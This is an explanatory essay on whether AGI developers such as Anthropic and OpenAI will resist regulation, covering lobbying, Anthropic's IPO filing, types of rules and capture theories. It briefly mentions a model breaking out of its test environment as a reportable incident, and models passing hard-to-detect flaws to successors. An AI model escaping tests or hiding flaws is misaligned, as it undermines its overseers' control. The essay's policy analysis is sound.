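# Will companies whose business depends on AGI resist regulation that interferes with it?

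## AGI companies and the rules that could interfere with them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Companies define it differently, and there is no agreed test for it. A small number of firms have made building AGI their purpose and have raised very large sums by promising to do so. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed or proposed rules that could attach conditions to this work, slow it, or stop parts of it.

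The question matters because the companies have money, technical knowledge that governments lack, and political access, all of which they could use to influence the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, nearly $6 million between them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts the government's "dearth of technical expertise" among the obstacles to regulating the field. In September 2026, the leading developers signed a voluntary self-regulation accord at the White House.

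AGI companies' public statements often suggest that they would not resist regulation. On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded by calling Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. VandeHei and Allen also noted that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first made such an appeal.

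### Who the companies are

Here, an AGI company is one that develops the most capable AI models and says it aims to reach AGI, or an equivalent under another name. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms working at the frontier at five to ten. Five clearly meet both parts of the definition: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI is the most explicit about AGI. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI intends to build AGI itself, but would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It also commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The mission as written could therefore survive a rule that kept OpenAI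 from building AGI, but the value of its investors' stake might not.

Anthropic tends to avoid the term "AGI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of "powerful AI" and describes a strategy of building it carefully enough that competitors copy the company's safety practices. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges its managers to weigh shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. The German market report *Anthropic-IPO* gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

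Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Alphabet's AI research arm, Google DeepMind, wrote in August 2026 that he had worked towards AGI his whole life and felt it was close, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Meta prefers the term "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, and renamed its research arm to match, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, says it aims to use AGI to understand the universe. Microsoft is a borderline case because, although it has a superintelligence team, most of its business is in other areas.

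The five companies differ greatly in AGI dependence, the share of a company's value and plans that it would lose if it could not keep building more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell very little besides models and products made from them. Google also has Search, YouTube and a cloud business, and Meta depends on advertising. xAI belongs to SpaceX, as *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) notes, so it shares a balance sheet with rocket and satellite internet businesses. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company when its shares began trading in November 2026. SpaceX had already listed in June, so the label makes sense only if it means a company with no other main business.

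A company's dependence on AGI is separate from its current revenue from AI. Under a ban on training new models, Anthropic or OpenAI could go on earning from existing models for some time, but they could not carry out their plans to build more advanced ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi discusses the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. He reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and each generation speeds up the next. He reports that Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

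The other companies' income from outside AGI also depends on AGI more than it appears to. Google's cloud business counts as other income, yet Anthropic alone plans to spend $111 billion on Google cloud contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. A rule that reduced Anthropic's training would therefore reduce Google's cloud orders. Companies that depend less on AGI can still lobby heavily. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.1 million. A large second business gives a company the means to resist regulation, even if its motive is weaker than that of a company that depends heavily on AGI.

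### Chip makers and venture investors

Some of the companies with the most to lose from a limit on AGI are not building it. Nvidia designs the chips on which most developers train their models, so a cap on training would limit part of its sales. It also owns shares in Anthropic. Khaleej Times listed AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's flotation, and five of those seven are primarily chip companies. In the third quarter, Nvidia lobbied on export controls and competition policy, among other subjects.

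Venture capital firms hold stakes in AGI companies and in hundreds of start-ups that build on their models or compete with them. Their interests can therefore differ from those of the largest developers, especially on models that anyone may download and modify. The Business Times, in *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington*, warned that lawmakers can no longer treat the technology industry as one bloc with one demand. An investor's campaign against a bill is evidence about an AGI company only if the company pays for it, directs it or belongs to the group that runs it. Otherwise, the campaign may even contradict the company's stated position.

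### The kinds of rule, by how far they reach

Most proposals apply to frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Laws often define these models by how much computing power or money a developer uses to train them. The proposals differ in how much say they leave the developer over whether to continue.

Transparency rules interfere least, because they make a developer publish or report what it does without giving anyone the power to stop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One of its two main parts would have made developers submit safety plans setting out how they would test for and reduce the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, for example when a model breaks out of its test environment. The effect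 of that duty depends largely on how a reportable incident is defined. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that Congress passed an incident-reporting law for cyberattacks in 2022 and that, four years later, there was still no settled meaning of a reportable "critical" incident. A company could therefore try to weaken such a rule by pushing for a narrow definition instead of opposing the bill.

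Outside audits go a step further because someone other than the developer checks the work. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, includes mandatory third-party audits. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* treats them as the baseline for responsible development. A company would have to open its test results and security arrangements to an auditor it does not control. Amodei proposes a more intrusive version, in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily.

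Liability for harm leaves every decision with the company but can make it pay for bad ones. The second part of SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harms and let the state's attorney general sue for damages if they did not. Before each release, a company would have to consider whether a court might later find its safeguards inadequate. Ranking liability above audits is a judgment, because a company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that it would not survive one anyway, may worry less about a lawsuit than about an upcoming audit.

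Under a blocking rule, a company needs approval before it releases a model, and a public authority can delay or forbid the release. Anthropic proposed such a rule in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

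A rule can require a model to be tested without requiring approval before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation ran past a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, the rule would do little more than delay releases. A company can therefore sincerely support mandatory testing and still oppose giving the government the power to block a release.

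Limits on training reach furthest because they affect models that do not yet exist. Amodei's November outline, as VandeHei and Allen summarize it, includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. The wait would apply even if the new model did AI research better than the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a yearly cap on the growth of AI capability. If Zvi is right about the place of recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's plan, the company's chief executive has asked for a limit on what it most depends on.

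Real bills combine these kinds of rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes transparency, audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and a partial override of state laws, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. A company may want the override of state laws enough to accept the rest of the bill.

### The forms of resistance

Resistance means any effort to defeat, weaken, delay, displace or evade a rule, whether in public or through others. The table orders the forms of resistance by how far each goes against the authority of the lawmakers who want the rule.

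| Form | What the company does | What becomes of the lawmakers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Request for amendment | Asks for a higher threshold or a lower penalty | They decide, on a text the company has helped to write |
| Open opposition | Argues publicly that the bill should fail | They can still pass it |
| Support for a weaker rival bill | Backs another text on the same subject | They can act and still achieve less |
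| Preemption | Asks a higher level of government to take over the subject | State lawmakers lose it |
| Campaign money | Pays to elect or defeat candidates | Different people may make it |
| Threat to leave | Warns that it will withdraw a product or move | They must weigh a loss of jobs or services |
| Lawsuit | Asks a court to strike the rule down | A judge can undo it |
| Non-compliance | Breaks the rule or arranges its work to escape it | The rule stands without effect |

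These tactics are not listed in order of effectiveness. An amendment that raises a threshold above every existing model can weaken a bill more than a failed lawsuit can. But some amendments fix real flaws. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a serious reason to object to thresholds based on training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They also note that developers would have an incentive to keep models just below any legal threshold, which would let them avoid the rules without breaking them. An amendment is resistance rather than repair if it would bind the company less.

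Federal preemption is when a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. An act of Congress does this most securely, because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. A presidential order has less force and works mainly by directing federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them. Preemption can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a maximum that they may not. It can also remove state rules without replacing them. CryptoSlate, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, described a Senate draft that would have barred state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed it, arguing that it could leave nobody overseeing the technology. Companies can fairly complain that state laws are inconsistent, since the same model might be regulated in one state and not in the next, but that is a reason to have a single national standard rather than none.

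Campaign money mostly moves through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Companies and individual executives give to these committees, which buy advertisements for or against candidates. The advertisements need not mention AI. Super PACs must name their donors to the federal election regulator, but a donor can give through a nonprofit that keeps its own donor list private. The spending also affects politicians it never targets, because they can see what happened to a colleague who sponsored a bill the donors opposed.

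The table omits lobbying totals because they do not show whether the money was spent for or against regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that tied record spending in the first half of 2026 partly to efforts to halt tougher regulation. But Anthropic, which spent $3.53 million in those months, also published its proposal for compulsory testing during that period. OpenAI's later filings list antitrust protection for sharing information, which rival developers might well need to slow down together.

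### What would count as evidence against resistance

Supporting a particular bill is stronger evidence that a company will accept regulation than publishing an essay in favor of regulation, which commits its author to little. The evidence is strongest when the bill covers the company's own models and gives an authority the power to block them. The company must also keep supporting the bill while committees fill in the details, and not fund trade groups or super PACs that work against it. Silence is weak evidence, since a trade group can oppose the bill on the company's behalf.

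It also matters who gains from a rule. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and a leader may benefit from a slowdown that preserves every company's position. Sacks objects that large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. That objection has less force against Anthropic's June thresholds, which would have exempted almost every start-up. Still, a company's support for a rule that it expects to hurt its rivals more is poor evidence that it would accept a rule that hurt it most.

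OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost". If so, it was willing to bear a loss that it chose and could end when it liked. That doesn't show that it would accept a binding rule, which would remove that choice. Companies' conduct under an actual order is better evidence, and there has been at least one such order. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Fable model, as Fakti.bg reported in *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

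Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits that also bind their competitors, and Zvi takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone. A company can hold this position and still accept regulation, since laws are designed to bind its competitors too. But it would be resisting regulation if it set a condition that no legislature could meet, such as requiring every country with an AI industry to agree first.

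## The argument that dependence on AGI leads to resistance

According to this argument, AGI companies will resist regulation because they would lose by it, even if their leaders sincerely want rules. Most of such a company's value comes from models it has not built yet, so a rule that delays or forbids those models lowers its value. A few firms bear this cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a smaller chance of disaster or misuse, and each person's share is small. The firms therefore have a strong reason to organize against the rule, while members of the public have only a weak reason to organize for it.

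The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organize more easily than large ones. Someone who campaigns for a safety law spends their own time and money, but would benefit from the law even if they did nothing. Most people therefore leave the work to others, even when they all want the law. This is less of a problem in a small group, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, and because members notice who is not contributing. Olson thought large groups could still organize if joining brought a private benefit, such as cheap insurance or professional contacts. But a campaign group cannot reserve a lower risk of AI disaster for its own members.

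In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a Wharton professor who specializes in technology and entrepreneurship, described Anthropic as "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. Hsu was pointing to a conflict of interest and did not predict how the company would lobby. Some advocates of AI safety laws do predict resistance. They argue that only investors and large technology companies can pay for frontier training, and that these backers would move their money and chips to a rival if a company put safety ahead of profit. They conclude that any company that stays at the frontier will oppose or try to soften binding rules, whatever its founders believe.

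### How much Anthropic depends on future models

The most detailed public evidence of AGI dependence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By November 10, the company's contractual obligations totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026), and some of the payments run to 2045. In a November 2 amendment to the filing, Anthropic estimated that it might also owe $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

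Anthropic cannot get out of many of these contracts. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, reported that Anthropic's cloud computing agreements total around $450 billion over seven to ten years and that most of them are noncancelable. The company must pay Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, on top of its $111 billion to Google, "regardless of actual usage". If a rule stopped it from training a model, Anthropic would still owe the money for the computers unless a contract excused it. It could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers with existing models, so not all of the money would be wasted.

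Anthropic has a good commercial reason to accept such terms. Computing capacity on short contracts costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That purchase was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

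Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Four quarters at that level would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the computing payments due over the next year. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to grow a great deal to pay for the computing it has already ordered. According to NDTV Profit, it told investors that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

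However, Anthropic is not close to running out of money. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months also looks worse than it is, because about $94 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose when the company's value rose while investors held notes convertible into shares.

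Some of the growth could come from models that Anthropic already has, since many businesses have barely begun to use them. But customers can switch when a rival releases something better. Zvi blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely on a period when its models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions seasonal effects. If he is right, a few months of falling behind were enough to slow Anthropic's growth, and a rule that held the company back for a year while its competitors continued would slow its growth much more.

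Anthropic's share price gives a rough idea of how much investors are paying for its future profits. The company first sold shares to the public at $83 each, in an initial public offering (IPO) that *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) called the largest ever. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those it had promised to staff and others. The opening trade at $111.50 raised the higher figure to $2 trillion. By the end of the first day the shares had fallen to $97.17, according to *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026).

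If Anthropic stopped growing with revenue of $68 billion a year, it would make a profit of about $10 billion a year at its third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. At 20 times that profit, a fairly generous price for a company that is not growing, it would be worth about $200 billion. More than four-fifths of its $1.1 trillion valuation would then depend on expected growth. The share that depends on models it has not yet built must be somewhat lower, because the company can still sell existing models to new customers, but nobody outside the company can tell how much lower.

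OpenAI probably depends on future models in much the same way, since it too sells little else, but there is no comparable way to check. It does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it has not had to publish a list of its contracts or the dates on which it must pay.

### Does Anthropic need AI that builds AI?

If Zvi is right that Anthropic expects to lose without recursive self-improvement, the filing is unusually direct evidence of dependence, because a limit on AI doing AI research would threaten the company's survival. News reports on the filing support only part of his interpretation.

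News reports confirm that Anthropic already uses its models to build their successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express. Anthropic also presented this as a danger, warning that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. But the claim that Anthropic would lose without full recursive self-improvement remains Zvi's interpretation.

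The incentive argument needs only the facts in the news reports. If AI already does much of the work on the next model, a compulsory wait before a new model can join that work would slow Anthropic down, whether or not the company could survive without that model. But Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI capable of building its own successors could bring enormous benefits and raise the risk of people losing control. The same post urged an industrywide pause in AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

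### What a list of risks can show

Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also listed its dispute with the Pentagon as a risk, along with fast-changing AI laws, which it said make it uncertain what it may develop and sell.

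This is weaker evidence of an intention to resist than it might seem, because lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue if the company left out a serious risk, whereas including a risk that never materializes does it little harm. Long lists are therefore common, as Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Anthropic's is long even so, taking up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Staff at the securities regulator can also ask for a fuller discussion of a risk before they let a share sale go ahead, so some passages may reflect their concerns more than the company's. National Law Review notes that it is hard for outsiders to tell which changes the staff prompted.

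The list cannot show how likely Anthropic thinks a risk is, how much its leaders worry about it, or what they would do to prevent it. Even careful readers disagree about the company's attitude. Nolan called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Zvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

A registration statement is better evidence on matters of fact. Anthropic could face legal claims for misstating the size of its contracts, so those figures deserve more trust than claims in a blog post or a speech. The list also shows which chains of events the company considers plausible. In the passage about sweeping regulation, the chain starts with an accident, possibly at a competitor. That gives Anthropic a reason to dislike strict rules, but also a reason to want its competitors to be careful.

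### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how dependence can make lobbying worthwhile. A firm is worth $1 trillion, and 80% of that value depends on future models. Losing its lead would destroy half of that 80%, and a proposed bill would raise the chance of this by 5 percentage points. The firm believes that a $100 million campaign would cut the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. The table compares this firm with one that is worth the same but depends on future models for only 20% of its value.

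| | 80% dependence | 20% dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Value that rests on future models | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Loss if the firm loses the lead | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss if the rule passes (5% of the line above) | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Saving from the campaign (1% of the line above) | $200 million | $50 million |
| Result after paying $100 million | Gain of $100 million | Loss of $50 million |

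With these numbers, the campaign pays for itself once dependence passes 40%, but the threshold would be different for a firm of another size. A company worth $4 trillion with 20% dependence also has $800 billion that depends on future models, so it would save the same $200 million. Whether a campaign pays for itself depends on the amount at stake, and the share matters only because it affects that amount. A large company such as Google could therefore have as strong a financial motive to lobby as Anthropic, even though it would survive a ban on new models far more easily.

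Resistance also depends on the kind of rule. If a transparency rule added only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of losing the lead, the more dependent firm's expected loss would be $400 million. The campaign would reduce that loss by $4 million but cost $100 million. If the argument is right, companies will put up with transparency rules and fight blocking rules and limits on training, so their support for a transparency law would not be evidence against the argument.

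Olson's point applies when several firms face the same bill. Five firms with 20% dependence would each save $50 million, so none of them would pay for the campaign alone. Together they would save $250 million, and they could split the cost through a trade group. If the bill would spare the American public $34 billion in expected harm, cutting its chances of passing by one percentage point would cost the public $340 million, which is more than the five firms would save. But spread over 340 million people, the loss is only a dollar each, and few people would write to their representative in Congress over that amount.

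The least reliable number in the example is the effect of the campaign, because nobody can measure a one-point change in a bill's chances. Anthropic spent $2.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter, which is tiny compared with the value it has at stake. If $100 million could change a bill's chances by a percentage point, and the company wanted to defeat strict rules, it would be expected to have spent much more. Campaign donations, which lobbying totals leave out, may account for part of the difference. But money may also buy less influence than it does in the example, or the company may not want to defeat the rules.

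### Staff, investors and cloud partners

The example treats a firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, several groups with their own money at stake can press its leaders to protect the share price.

Employees are one such group. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports from the filing that people hold options to buy about 1.77 billion shares and will receive more than a billion promised shares over time. At $83 each, the promised shares alone were worth about $89 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so if current staff hold all the promised shares, that is nearly $17 million each on average. If Anthropic lost 2% of its value, as the firm in the example would under the rule, its average employee would lose more than $300,000, not counting options.

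Most employees cannot avoid the risk of a fall in the share price by selling at once. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but lock-up agreements prevent most existing shareholders from selling the rest for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. Many employees will therefore still hold large stakes when a new Congress meets in January 2027. But many have also promised shares to charity. Zvi explains that Anthropic gives employees a special class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to how much they have pledged. Someone who has given away most of their shares has less personal reason to fear a fall in the price, although the charity would receive less.

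Outside investors have less formal power than the argument suggests. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the company's seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, and most of the business partners that own shares hold non-voting ones. Outside investors therefore could not order Anthropic to fight a bill, but they could refuse to buy more shares or bonds, which matters to a company whose commitments are almost seven times its cash.

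So far, investors have not clearly punished Anthropic for talking about limits. Amodei called for slower progress in September, and some investors worried before the IPO about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic still sold its shares above its initial range of $70 to $78. Buyers may have thought a slowdown unlikely, or expected Anthropic to do well under one. The price valued Anthropic at less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October, but the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since then, so fear of regulation need not be the explanation.

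Cloud partners have mixed interests. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the IPO price, and each expects to sell Anthropic at least $110 billion of computing. As shareholders, they would lose if a rule reduced Anthropic's value. They are better protected as suppliers, because Anthropic must pay them even if it uses less computing, so they would lose mainly if it could not pay. They also compete with Anthropic, so a rule that slowed only Anthropic might help their own models.

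One of Anthropic's direct competitors now has a financial interest in its growth. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Contracts like this give competitors a common interest in keeping training going, which makes it easier for them to organize against limits on it.

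### Rivals and disasters

The $20 billion loss in the example comes entirely from the chance that the firm loses its lead. That makes sense if the rule applies only to that firm or costs it more than its rivals. If the rule slows all of them equally, the firm need not lose its lead, and most of that loss disappears. But the firm may still have a strong financial reason to resist, because its income would arrive later. If investors discount future income by 10% a year, a three-month delay to the whole $800 billion costs the firm about $19 billion, unless slower competition also lets it spend less.

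The example also ignores what a disaster would cost the firm itself. Suppose its leaders believe that the rule would make a disaster that wipes out the company 2 percentage points less likely. For a firm worth $1,000 billion, that protection is worth $20 billion, which equals the expected loss from the rule. If they expected a larger reduction, they should support the rule on financial grounds alone. Leaders who take the danger seriously could plausibly reach that conclusion. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, though a particular rule might do little to change it.

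A disaster could still harm everyone else far more than it harms the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that did $5,000 billion of damage would cost the owners of this firm at most $1,000 billion. Insurance would not necessarily cover the rest. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the most extreme case, the danger does not affect the financial calculation at all. Zvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Fear of a disaster can therefore persuade a company to accept some rules that it would fight in the simple example, but the company will still tend to want weaker rules than the public would choose.

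## The argument that the companies will seek rules they can shape

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if it costs competitors more. According to this second argument, AGI companies will therefore ask for regulation and help write it, rather than fight regulation as such. They will end up with rules that they can meet easily and newcomers cannot.

The best-known version of this argument is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can forbid others to compete with them, which they cannot do alone. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the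 Future*). One of his examples was American aviation, where the regulator had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Politicians agree to such rules because the industry can offer them votes and money, while passengers have little incentive to organize, as Olson described.

Stigler's theory explains why a whole industry might want a rule that keeps outsiders out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how one firm can use a rule against others in the same industry. If the rule raises everyone's costs but raises the rivals' costs more, the rivals have to charge more or sell less. The favored firm can then raise its own prices or take their customers, and it may gain more than the rule costs it. The usual example is American coal mining, where owners of large mechanized mines had a reason to welcome a high industrywide wage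 because smaller mines used more labor per ton.

Such a rule is easier to pass if someone else supports it for better reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article, after laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public while taking the bootleggers' money, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers' support did not make the Baptists wrong about drink. The pattern fits AI imperfectly, because the same company can have founders who fear a disaster and shareholders who would profit from the rule.

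### A fixed cost of $20 million

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, large or small, $20 million a year for staff, lawyers and an outside auditor. The table shows the effect on three firms that each make a profit of 10% of revenue.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $600 million | $50 billion |
| Profit before the law | $10 million | $60 million | $5 billion |
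| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Profit after the law | Loss of $10 million | $40 million | $4.98 billion |
| Profit if the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million | $10 million | $40 million | $4.98 billion |

As a share of revenue, the start-up's burden is 500 times the large company's. If two such start-ups closed and their customers moved to the large company, it would earn an extra $20 million in profit, enough to cover its own compliance costs. A third closure would give it a net gain.

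An exemption for small firms removes this advantage over start-ups. The burden then falls most heavily on the mid-sized firm, which loses a third of its profit, and a firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay there. The large company still pays but gains little over its main competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Meta can all afford $20 million.

The result also depends on the cost being fixed. A law that cost each firm 2% of its revenue would take $2 million from the start-up and $1 billion from the large company, and would give neither an advantage over the other. A rule that delayed the large company's next model could cost it far more than $20 million and cost an exempt start-up nothing. The theory therefore helps explain why companies might support transparency rules and audits, whose costs are mostly fixed. It is much less useful for explaining why a company would support blocking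 rules or limits on training, unless the company is ahead and expects the limits to keep it ahead.

### Strict rules or weak ones?

If the theory describes AI lobbying well, people who follow that lobbying closely should see companies asking for strict rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about what the industry wants and how it tries to get it. The experts were mostly researchers and staff of civil society groups, along with one serving and one former congressional staffer. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing.

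Most interviewees feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no market to protect because AI was not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, now that Anthropic earns nearly $17 billion in a quarter. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This objection still applies to newcomers who want to build frontier models, but not to smaller firms that train cheaper ones.

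In 15 of the 17 interviews, the interviewees named agenda-setting as a method, which means influencing the problems and solutions that lawmakers consider. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. A company can set the agenda by publishing a safety policy that lawmakers later use as a model. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid further spending, while their competitors would have to catch up.

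Even so, most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues use a demanding definition of capture, which requires industry influence to result in policy that harms the public interest. There was also very little regulation of general-purpose AI to capture in early 2024.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news reports instead of interviews. The team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, Carnegie Mellon, Delft and Edinburgh, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to paying for research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that served to justify the industry's conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15). Both are arguments for fewer rules, which again suggests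 that the industry mostly wants to be left alone.

The counts are uncertain because they depend on who read the articles and which articles were chosen. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing it they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Reporters rarely witness private lobbying, so the low figure may reflect news coverage more than the companies' behavior. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

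### Calls for more evidence

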